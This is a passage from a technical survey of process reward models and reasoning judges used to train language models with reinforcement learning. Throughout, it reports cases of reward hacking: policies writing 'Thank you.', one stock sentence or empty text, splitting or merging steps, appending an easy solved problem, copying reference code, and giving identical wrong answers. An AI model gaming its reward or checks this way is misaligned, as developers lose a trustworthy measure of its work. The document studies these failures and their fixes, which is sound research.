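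Every run that used the PRM alone eventually ended in reward hacking. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's reward rose at about step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the question and the text so far, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not it is the entire response.

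Policies also collapsed to writing single-step responses, more because of the baseline than the PRM. An earlier version of the method subtracted the other responses' average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1, an eight-step response loses 0.8 and a one-step response loses 0.1, even when both earned the same reward. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, so its whole solution counted as one. Subtracting a baseline for each token, scaled by a fixed maximum length, removed this advantage.

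Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the empty responses in these runs, but not every collapse. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards and kept the answer rewards. Until step 360, the long, repetitive responses were all wrong. At step 361, some with right answers appeared and earned full marks. Four steps later, accuracy and reward collapsed, and the policy then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

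Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse. The timing fits, but giving the responses a reward of zero did not help much. They attribute this to the policy switching to repetition in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed. The PRM did not penalise the repetition either, probably because its training data contained no examples of it. Since the answers were right, checking more answers would not have exposed the problem.

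### The same code with other PRMs

In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the training with PURE's code and the same three policies, using three runs per setting. They trained a new PRM from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the human labels in PRM800K. All three policies hacked it, even when a tenth of the problems had an answer reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy lasted several hundred steps, and in one comparison it collapsed earlier with the answer rewards than without them. The collapsed policies wrote empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

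The protection that Cheng and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold for every PRM. The two PRMs had different base models and training methods, and either difference could explain why.

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a PRM without any human labels or answer keys. They showed a language model about 13 solutions at a time, with a plus or minus sign after each step, and measured the probability it assigned to each sign. The PRM learned to place the first errors where these probabilities were highest. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed their training on this reward alone with no sign of hacking. On three benchmarks, the smaller one scored about 4 points higher on average than it did after training with an answer key.

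Qwen2.5-7B did hack the new PRM at around step 100, but less crudely. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly wrote out the two cases, stopped there, and received a reward of 0.99.

When the two PRMs were used to pick the best of eight finished solutions, they performed almost identically, with average accuracy of 60.0% for the PRM trained on human labels and 60.1% for the unsupervised one. A developer who ran only this test would have had no warning that policies would exploit one of them much sooner.

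To find out whether the labels or the training method made the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM in the conventional way on the unsupervised PRM's labels. Qwen2.5-7B still hacked the reward, but it did so by writing the complete solution as one long step instead of writing empty responses. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the pattern of labels, though they ran this test with only one policy.

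### Elaborate errors and empty caution

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO. The reward came entirely from one of two published PRMs. They also recorded accuracy but did not reward it.

| | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Chance of success | Absence of an error |
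| Reward for a solution | Score of the last step | Lowest score |
| Reward during training | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy during training | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One stock sentence |

Tiwari and colleagues summarise the two runs as having rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%. The set has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one right answer.

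To see what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, they had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had an average reward of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. After rewording, the trained policy's average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

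and Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so the trained policy does seem to have found wording that this kind of PRM favours. The comparison would be stronger if it included reworded solutions from the untrained policy.

The other 57% remained after a change of wording, but accuracy stayed near zero, so it isn't evidence of better reasoning. It probably reflects steps that only look like a serious attempt at the problem.

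The policy trained with the Qwen PRM ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error, and it receives only one score, which is therefore its lowest. In a separate test, removing the question lowered this PRM's scores by only 0.07 on average, which helps explain why one sentence could work for every problem.

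Stopping early is less useful against the Skywork PRM, because the last step has to look close to success. The rule for combining scores may therefore explain much of the difference between the two policies. However, Tiwari and colleagues did not vary the rule separately, and the PRMs also differ in size and training data.

### Weak policies and hard problems

AIME is far too difficult for this policy, so the low accuracy alone is weak evidence about the PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, even with a reward for right answers. Another 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, so size is not the only obstacle. Tiwari and colleagues ran no comparison with an answer key, and their policy might have stayed near zero with that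 reward too.

The difficulty of the problems does not justify the high rewards. When an answer key determines the reward, a group of wrong solutions provides no training signal for GRPO because they all receive the same reward. A PRM still ranks those solutions, so training moves the policy towards whichever errors score highest.

Difficulty can also speed up hacking. *Kevin* (2025), a report on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When a model cannot produce a correct program, a copied one may be the only response in the group with a positive reward. In a group of sixteen, GRPO then gives that copy an advantage of about +3.9. Switching to a 32-billion-parameter model helped, but some hacking remained until stricter format checks gave such responses zero reward.

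The PURE experiments show that hacking doesn't require a weak policy or very hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72% of the 500 MATH problems before training and still ended up writing "Thank you." But its accuracy rose first, so a developer could have stopped training in time and kept a better model. A policy the same size as Tiwari and colleagues', but specialised in mathematics, also improved on MATH problems before it hacked its PRM. A weak policy on hard problems may start hacking without improving first. The experiment in *Reward Under Attack* is therefore good evidence that these PRMs reward bad solutions, but little evidence of how much a capable policy could learn from them.

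### What developers have done since

DeepSeek has since trained with a learned judge of reasoning, though it works differently from the PRMs the company rejected. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained one language model to find faults in mathematical proofs and rewarded another for writing better proofs. A further check, called meta-verification, reduces the number of nonexistent faults the judge reports. To label proofs that are hard to verify, DeepSeek uses extra computation instead of human annotators. Training alternates between the judge and the proof writer. *DeepSeek-R1* had given this kind of retraining as a reason to avoid PRMs, but proofs often have no final answer to check instead.

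For its general models, DeepSeek still relies mainly on verifiable tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes supervised training followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, with no new algorithms. It attributes essentially all the gains to increasing the number and variety of verifiable tasks and environments.

Developers who use step rewards for agents have run into the same problems as in mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes web agents that kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form, because they received a reward for each field. It recommends rewarding efficiency and similar extras only once the agent reaches its goal. But if every reward depends on success, an agent that always fails at first learns nothing, so penalties for unsafe or badly formatted actions should always apply.

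Another remedy is to use the step reward only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on agents that edit video. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated this reward hacking. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, against 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the process reward added little there even when it did no harm.

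On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek now uses, can itself serve as a process reward. The policy writes a response, and a teacher model supplies a reward for each token:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{policy}}(y_t)$$

Both probabilities depend on the preceding text. The reward is higher for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the policy does. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the reward is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy matches the teacher. Strange text that the teacher would not write therefore lowers the reward. *What Broke & Why* recommends the method when the teacher is valid, because there is no learned scorer to exploit. The teacher's validity matters because a policy that matches the teacher exactly also reproduces its mistakes.

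## Four ways to pay for the same step verdicts

When two policies exploit two process reward models in different ways, the cause could be the reward models, their labels, or the rule that turns scores into a reward. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) varied the judge and the rule separately. They trained three judges on the same kind of labels and used each with the same reward, then combined the best judge with four different rewards. They call the method ScalePRM in a revised version of the paper.

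### Labels from repeated checking

ScalePRM needs no answer key and no human labels. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. Each check gave a reason and a verdict for every step, followed by a verdict on the answer. If $v_i^{(j)}$ is the verdict of check $j$ on step $i$, the label for the step is the majority verdict:

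$$v_i^{*} = \arg\max_{v\,\in\,\{\text{correct},\,\text{incorrect}\}} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbf{1}\bigl[v_i^{(j)} = v\bigr]$$

Rahman and colleagues then randomly picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step and used its text as a training example for the judge. About 63,000 examples remained after filtering.

If a model judges a step correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, at least nine of its sixteen votes will be correct 93% of the time. But voting doesn't remove shared errors, as the panel of five judges showed on factual questions. Sixteen checks by one model are probably even less independent than the votes of those five judges.

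On ProcessBench, a judge trained on single checks scored 63.9, one trained on majority labels for each step scored 67.5, and one trained with voting only on the final verdict scored 66.6. When the checking model was given the right answer, the judge scored 66.4, so on this test voting was at least as good a source of labels as the answer key. Rahman and colleagues did not combine voting with the answer key.

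### Three judges with the same reward

All three judges started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One learned to give only a verdict on the whole solution. Another gave a verdict on each step before the final verdict, and the last also wrote a reason before each step verdict. The reward used only the final verdict:

$$R_i = f_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the judge accepts solution $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is 1 if the solution follows the format rules. GRPO turned the reward into one advantage for the whole solution, so all three policies received equally detailed rewards.

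The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had first learned from 113,000 worked solutions to put a tag around each step. Rahman and colleagues then trained it on 17,000 other problems, sampling 16 solutions to each. The table gives average accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The first row comes from the paper's comparison of the judges. The other rows are averages of the paper's separate benchmark scores, which do not match the first row.

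| Scores | Before RL | Verdict only | Step verdicts | Step verdicts with reasons | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of judges | 29.67% | 33.53% | 34.0% | 41.13% | 38% |
| Benchmark scores, one answer per problem | 28.5% | – | 42.0% | 45.1% | 42.3% |
| Benchmark scores, mean of 16 answers | 31.5% | – | 37.5% | 44.3% | 40.3% |

Step verdicts without reasons raised accuracy by 0.5 points over a bare verdict, which means little because one AIME problem moves this average by 1.1 points. Written reasons added another 7.1 points in the comparison of judges, and 3.1 or 6.8 points by the other two measures. All three measures show a gain, but its size is uncertain.

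This gain cannot come from where the reward was attached, since that was the same in every run. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to richer feedback, but the policy never saw the reasons. It received a 0 or a 1, so the reasons could help only by changing the verdicts. A likely explanation is that writing out a check lets the judge redo a calculation before it commits to a verdict. (Other researchers have trained judges' reasoning directly.)

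The judge that wrote reasons was the better one for training, but it scored lower on ProcessBench, 65.7 against 67.5 for the judge that did not write them. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a fixed set of solutions, whereas training depended on the judge's final verdict on solutions that kept changing. In the experiments with unsupervised PRMs, a test on finished solutions was also a poor predictor of what would happen in training.

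The judge with reasons also beat the answer key by 3 to 4 points, which is surprising because the key should be more accurate about answers. The judge may have rejected right answers with faulty steps, and rejecting such answers raised AIME scores for Ding and colleagues. Other possible explanations are that the judge had learned from a 32-billion-parameter model, much larger than the policy, and that its reward enforced format rules missing from the formula for the answer-key reward. Rahman and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. They did train a policy on random rewards, and its accuracy stayed at 29.67%, so an arbitrary reward would not have produced the improvement.

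### Four rewards from the same judge

The other comparison keeps the judge that writes reasons and changes what happens to its verdicts. The simplest reward is the final verdict, as before. The next adds the share of steps that the judge marks as correct. If it approves $k_i$ of $n_i$ steps, then

$$R_i = f_i\left(0.4\,\frac{k_i}{n_i} + 0.6\,y_i\right)$$

Both of these give every token in a solution the same advantage.

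Selective advantage starts from the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ that the final verdict produces, but applies it only to steps whose own verdict agrees with it. For token $t$ in step $j$,

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases}\hat{A}_i & \text{if } \hat{A}_i \ge 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is marked correct}\\ \hat{A}_i & \text{if } \hat{A}_i < 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is marked incorrect}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

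The global step reward mixes the final verdict with a separate advantage for the steps:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = 0.8\,\hat{A}_i + 0.2\sum_{m=j}^{n_i}\frac{c_{i,m}/n_i - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $c_{i,m}$ is +1 if the judge marks step $m$ correct and −1 otherwise. $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards $c_{i,m}/n_i$ over all steps of all solutions to the problem.

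The table below shows the advantages each rule gives solution C from the earlier group of four, assuming the judge's verdicts are accurate. Solution C has three sound steps and then a mistake that makes its answer wrong. The last column is average accuracy on the same three benchmarks.

| Reward | Advantages of C's three sound steps | Advantage of C's mistake | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
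| Final verdict | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 41.13% |
| Verdict plus share of correct steps | −0.57, −0.57, −0.57 | −0.57 | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 44.0% |
| Global step reward | −0.50, −0.67, −0.85 | −1.03 | 41.19% |

Selective advantage did best, beating the final verdict by 2.9 points. That lead amounts to two or three AIME problems, so it is weaker evidence than the gap between the judges. Selective advantage resembles DRACO, which spreads an advantage over steps, but it discards the advantage of mismatched steps instead of moving it elsewhere. The global step reward did no better than the final verdict, even though it assigns credit in finer detail.

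### Splitting steps

The reward that includes the share of correct steps did worst because the policy learned to divide its work into smaller steps. If a failed solution has one wrong step out of 4, the step term is worth

$$0.4\times\tfrac{3}{4} = 0.30$$

If the policy writes the same solution in 12 steps and the mistake still fills only one of them, the term is worth

$$0.4\times\tfrac{11}{12} \approx 0.37$$

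The reward is higher even though the mathematics has not changed. A difference of 0.07 is small next to the 0.6 for a correct answer, but when every solution in a group fails, the step term alone determines the update, as with the mixed rewards of Palandye and colleagues. If half the solutions have 4 steps and half have 12, with one mistake each, GRPO gives the short ones an advantage of −1 and the long ones an advantage of +1.

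Rahman and colleagues show two of the policy's solutions to a problem about number bases. The one from training update 80 has 19 steps and the one from update 270 has 39, and both reach the right answer, 70. The longer solution includes separate steps for remarks such as calling 97 "another number in base b". It also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. The shorter solution doesn't make this mistake. If the judge caught it, the penalty was only 0.4/39, or about 0.01.

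Selective advantage has no term for the share of correct steps, but policies trained with it also split their steps, and do so even more. Rahman and colleagues found that the judge performed poorly on very long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect. In a failed solution, only those marked steps keep their negative advantage. If the judge marks one of 4 equally long steps, training discourages a quarter of the text, but if it marks one of 12, training discourages only a twelfth. Successful solutions keep nearly all of their positive advantage however long they are. Training therefore discourages failed solutions less as they grow longer.

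The format rules already in force did not stop the policy from splitting its steps. Rahman and colleagues write that selective advantage had this problem "without step penalties", which implies that a penalty on the number of steps prevented it, but they do not define the penalty. The 44.0% therefore cannot be credited to the selective rule alone. Palandye and colleagues could penalize solutions much longer than a reference solution, but ScalePRM has no reference solution for comparison. Another option is to use the lowest step score, as Cheng and colleagues did. The remedy that clearly worked was to drop the step term and reward only the final verdict.

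### Merging steps

Under the global step reward, the policy instead put its whole solution inside a single step tag. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by step count, which gives a single correct step 1/1 but each of four correct steps only 1/4. This explanation is incomplete because the four quarters also add up to 1. The advantage of merging comes from subtracting the average afterwards.

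For example, suppose a group contains four flawless solutions, three with four steps and one with a single step. The group has thirteen step rewards, twelve of 0.25 and one of 1. Their mean is about 0.31 and their standard deviation about 0.20, so normalisation turns the rewards into

$$\frac{1-0.31}{0.20}\approx +3.46 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.25-0.31}{0.20}\approx -0.29$$

The sum from the first step to the end is +3.46 for the merged solution and −1.15 for each of the others. All four have the same final verdict, so it contributes nothing. After weighting by 0.2, the merged solution has an advantage of +0.69, and the first step of each of the others has −0.23. Training thus moves the policy away from flawless solutions because they are divided into steps. The early version of PURE had a similar fault when it subtracted an average once per step.

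After merging, the judge still treated the text inside the tag as several steps and typically marked the first one as correct. That verdict became the reward for the entire solution, so a mistake in a later step did not turn the only step reward from +1 to −1.

The rule comes from *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which divides by the step count to avoid favoring longer or shorter solutions. Its setting was safer because an answer key supplied the reward for the final answer, the judge trained alongside the policy, and the weight on the step rewards fell from 0.1 to 0.001 to reduce the risk of reward hacking. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. On a small word puzzle, however, a policy trained with a frozen, inaccurate judge ended up performing worse than one trained without a judge. ScalePRM also uses a frozen judge and keeps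 the weight on steps at 0.2 throughout.

Rahman and colleagues again identify a step penalty as the missing safeguard. Even with the penalty, which may have stopped the merging, this reward scored about the same as the final verdict, at 41.19% against 41.13%.

### Appending a solved problem

Rewarding only the final verdict was also unsafe on its own. Without format rules, the policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add another problem it could solve. In one response, it had to find how long a 9-kilometre walk takes, including a coffee stop. It answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204 minutes. It then correctly multiplied a two-number matrix by −½ and repeated this second exercise. The judge gave the response a reward of 1.

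If the policy can solve the given problem 20% of the time, honest attempts earn about 0.2 on average from an accurate judge. If the response ends with an easy problem and the judge grades that one instead, it earns close to 1. With either judge that gave step verdicts, the average training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates. The judge that gave only a verdict failed suddenly at about update 400. Test accuracy fell to near zero in all three runs. More detailed checking did not prevent these failures, and the judge that trained the best policy under the format rules was among the first to fail without them.

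The rules require one answer tag, one boxed expression and no text after the answer. A response that breaks any of them gets zero reward, so appending a problem no longer helps. This fix worked in the reported runs that used the final verdict.

The same trick appeared with a very different scorer in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded a policy for self-certainty, a measure of a model's confidence in the text it writes. When a fixed copy of the original model measured confidence, the policy began to append solved problems at around update 100. Measuring confidence with the current policy instead prevented this. But when Rahman and colleagues tested the self-certainty method, accuracy collapsed after 150 updates as the policy learned to give wrong answers confidently.

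### Using the vote itself as the reward

Votes produced good labels for ScalePRM's judges. Rahman and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses votes without a judge, rewarding every answer that matches the most common of the policy's own 16 answers. At first the policy kept up with one trained on the answer key, but it collapsed after 150 updates, having learned to give identical wrong answers.

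A policy that gives the same answer 16 times receives the full reward every time, whether or not the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1. ScalePRM's labels avoid the problem because the votes come from a separate model before training begins. Yue and Vance used the policy's own answers, but they also avoided the problem because they counted the votes once, before training, and kept the result.

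Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how a question settles on one answer when the vote continues during training. If two answers start nearly level, chance decides which gets more votes in the first few groups, and the reward then widens the lead. In the simplest case, where each answer's score can change independently, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

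$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two answers in log-odds, $\eta$ the size of the training steps, $\bar{\sigma}$ the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. In one simulated example with eight votes per group, the runner-up won 30% of the time. A right answer that starts slightly ahead can therefore lose by bad luck. Smaller training steps make the early leader safer, but this helps only if the leader is right.

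Hwang and colleagues also trained language models on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, the answer did not later change for any of the 1,792 decided questions.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side. It compared the updates that votes and answer keys would produce from the same responses. In five models, the expected updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. A question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output, so a wrong vote on one question mattered little if other questions moved the policy in the right direction. The update from the votes still raised the expected share of right answers on 82% of 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

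What matters in this account is whether the errors have something in common. If each verdict of an answer key flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G$$

where $G$ is the update from the correct key. With 30% of verdicts flipped, the update has 40% of its strength but keeps its direction. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share by a common rule, rejecting the longest right responses and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the direction was lost. The experiments on factual questions had the same pattern, with scattered errors doing far less damage to new questions than errors concentrated in a category.

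Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when questions share errors, or when training repeats the same questions until errors build up. The second condition may explain the collapse after 150 updates. If each update used 256 problems, as the stated batch size suggests, training had gone through all 17,000 problems more than twice by then.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used only 1,024 questions. With 64 questions per update, their policies saw each one about 31 times in 500 updates. Majority voting improved only models already specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved for a while but collapsed after 500 updates, converging on a single output that maximised agreement.

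## Scoring the reasoning together with the answer

A majority vote can reward a wrong answer, and an answer key rewards a right answer no matter how the policy reached it. Many developers therefore keep the answer key, or a set of tests, and add a judge that scores the whole chain of reasoning, often on several criteria such as logic and factual accuracy. The key or tests catch wrong answers, so the judge doesn't have to, but the developer must decide how to combine the judge's score with the answer check.

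### Adding, multiplying or setting a condition

Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be the judge's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. An additive reward pays for the answer and the reasoning separately. A multiplicative reward pays for their product. A conditional reward pays for the answer and adds the reasoning score only when the answer is right:

$$R_{\text{add}} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)s \qquad R_{\text{mult}} = a\,s \qquad R_{\text{cond}} = a + a\,s$$

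The table shows these rules applied to the four solutions from the earlier example. The reasoning score is the share of sound steps, and the additive reward weights the answer and the reasoning equally. Each cell shows the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Solution | Answer | Sound steps | Added | Multiplied | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4 of 4 | 1.00, +1.24 | 1.00, +1.51 | 2.00, +1.26 |
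| B | right | 2 of 4 | 0.75, +0.58 | 0.50, +0.30 | 1.50, +0.70 |
| C | wrong | 3 of 4 | 0.38, −0.41 | 0, −0.90 | 0, −0.98 |
| D | wrong | 0 of 4 | 0, −1.40 | 0, −0.90 | 0, −0.98 |

All three rules rank A above B and B above C. The answer reward alone scored A and B equally, and the step reward alone ranked C above B. Multiplying reinforces B only weakly because half of its steps are unsound. Only adding distinguishes C's single mistake from D's complete failure.

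When every answer in a group is right, adding, multiplying and the conditional rule give rewards of $\lambda + (1-\lambda)s$, $s$ and $1+s$, respectively. GRPO removes the constants and the scale, so the advantages are identical. When every answer is wrong, multiplying and the conditional rule give every solution zero, and the policy learns nothing. With adding, the update then depends entirely on the reasoning score, which is how ScalePRM's policy could gain from splitting its steps.

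The weights in an additive reward matter for the same reason. A right answer is certain to outrank a wrong one only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CAPO* with a reward of 2 for a right answer and a penalty on the text of each step that a 72-billion-parameter judge marked as wrong. With a penalty of 2, the text of a flawed step in a right solution earns 0, the same as a sound step in a wrong solution, and with a penalty of 5 it earns −3.

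Xie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with four different penalty sizes. Its average score on three math benchmarks was 29.3% with a penalty of 0.1, 30.2% with 1, 29.5% with 2 and 26.2% with 5. Only the drop at 5 is large enough to mean much. When the penalty dominated, the policy wrote long series of easy, correct steps and got fewer answers right. They also found that judging steps could slow learning at first and became useful later, when many solutions already had the right answer. Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern when flawed solutions earned nothing.

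*SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and multiplies the score for its answer by a score for its reasoning. A judge checks whether the reasoning is logical, whether the image and known facts support it, and whether it leads to the answer. The reasoning score is the share of these checks passed. The product has a third factor, which is 1 if the model correctly chose between reasoning at length and answering directly, and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess on a hard problem without any reasoning therefore earns only a small reward for its format. Compared with training on answers alone, adding the reasoning score raised results on four mathematics and logic benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

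If the reward is a product and the judge mistakenly gives a right solution a reasoning score of zero, that solution earns no more than a wrong one. Under the conditional rule, it would still earn 1. *ReCode* (2025) applies a condition of this kind to programming and counts the reasoning score only if the program passes its tests. The policy then can't make up for a failing program with a high reasoning score. Under any of the three rules, it can still earn more on a passing program by exploiting the judge.

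### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Some flaws in reasoning are easy to detect without knowing the subject. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on multiple-choice law questions with a reward for right answers. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option, from 7% to 31%. In some of these responses, the policy rejected every option in its reasoning and then picked one anyway.

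Lin and colleagues added a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads the reasoning without the final answer and lists the options the reasoning supports. The reward penalizes the policy if this list differs from its answer, or if the judge can't determine which options the reasoning supports. The judge needs to interpret sentences such as "option B is invalid", but it doesn't need legal knowledge. Before using this reward, they trained the policy on 500 questions to discuss the options one at a time. Without this training, the policy could have avoided contradictions by writing shallow reasoning with few explicit judgments.

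The full method raised the average share of consistent responses across law and medicine from 75.3% to 91.8%, and the share that were both correct and consistent from 51.4% to 58.9%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 61.1% to 61.3%. The full method also recombined easy answer options into harder questions. Without that step, consistency was almost as high, at 91.6%, but accuracy fell to 59.3%, so the judge made the responses more consistent but not more accurate.

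A judge with more to check can do better on both. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates a short list of checkpoints for each problem by sampling eight solutions, keeping those with the right answer, and having a language model summarise the steps they share. This worked for 67% of about 39,000 problems with images. The reward is a weighted sum of the answer check and the share of checkpoints that a judge finds in the reasoning.

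The table compares this reward with two others on the same 7-billion-parameter policy, with results averaged over five benchmarks. Strict accuracy counts a right answer only if the reasoning leads to it.

| Training | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Right answers that contradict the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% | 6.7% |
| Answer and a judge without checkpoints | 53.1% | 49.4% | 3.7% |
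| Answer and a judge with checkpoints | 55.3% | 53.2% | 2.0% |

Training on answers raised accuracy by almost 5 points but strict accuracy by less than 2. A judge without checkpoints mostly reduced contradictions, and adding checkpoints also produced more right answers. Strict accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since a bad argument can be consistent with a right answer. A shortcut that appears in most of the policy's successful solutions can also become a checkpoint, and a valid but unusual method may miss several checkpoints.

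### Miracle steps

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* studies solutions with correct answers but unsound reasoning. Four annotators examined solutions from a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on final answers and counted 131 flaws of six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

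In 21 cases, the right result appeared after steps that did not lead to it. The paper calls this a miracle step. One problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The policy tried two pairs that failed, wrote down the correct pair with no derivation, checked it only for $n=1$ and gave it as the only solution.

A likely explanation is that the policy could already produce the answer without deriving it. The researchers made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Guessing alone can't explain these rates, because many of the competition problems have answers anywhere from 0 to 999. The researchers suggest that the policy memorised some answers before reinforcement learning, and that an answer-only reward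 then reinforces recalling an answer as strongly as deriving it.

The proposed remedy is a judge that scores the whole solution against a rubric written for the problem. The main measure is Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has both a right answer and sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% after training that rewarded answers alone and 62.6% after training with the rubrics. Miracle steps became 71% less common.

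The gap between this measure and the ordinary one, which ignores the reasoning, narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. The smaller gap accounts for about 10 of the 36 points gained, and the other 26 came from the policy reaching the right answer on more problems. So the rubrics seem to have helped the policy solve more problems and explain its solutions better. In general, though, rewarding stated reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

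Leading models of 2025 had similar flaws on 32 problems that the small policy had answered correctly but never with sound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning would probably be less common on ordinary problems.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps another model

Yu and colleagues found that a policy's written reasoning may have little effect on its answer. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of reasoning on the answer and include it in the reward. Their method, TraceLift, uses two models. The policy, called the planner, writes only the reasoning. A frozen model, called the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning, then writes the final answer or program, which is then checked with an answer key or tests.

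The executor also attempts each problem several times with the reasoning and several times without it. If $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_0$ are the two success rates, the uplift is $u = \hat{p} - \hat{p}_0$, and the reward is

$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,s\,u$$

where $V$ is 1 if the executor's output passes and 0 if it fails, and $s$ is a reasoning score from 0 to 1.

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts on its own and in every attempt with the planner's reasoning. The uplift is 0.67, so the reward is 0.80 for reasoning with a score of 0.9 and 0.60 for reasoning with a score of 0.3. If the reasoning instead causes every attempt to fail, the uplift is −0.33 and the rewards are −0.15 and −0.05, respectively. Harmful reasoning therefore receives a larger penalty when its score is higher.

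Averaged over the executor's random choices, the reward equals

$$0.5\,q_0 + 0.5\,(1+s)\,u$$

where $q_0$ is the executor's chance of success without reasoning and $u$ is now the true uplift. GRPO removes $q_0$, which is the same for every response to a problem. What remains, $(1+s)u$, has the form of the conditional reward, $(1+s)a$, with uplift in place of a right answer. One consequence is that the reasoning score has no effect when the uplift is zero. If the executor always solves a problem unaided, sound reasoning earns no more than flawed reasoning that does no harm.

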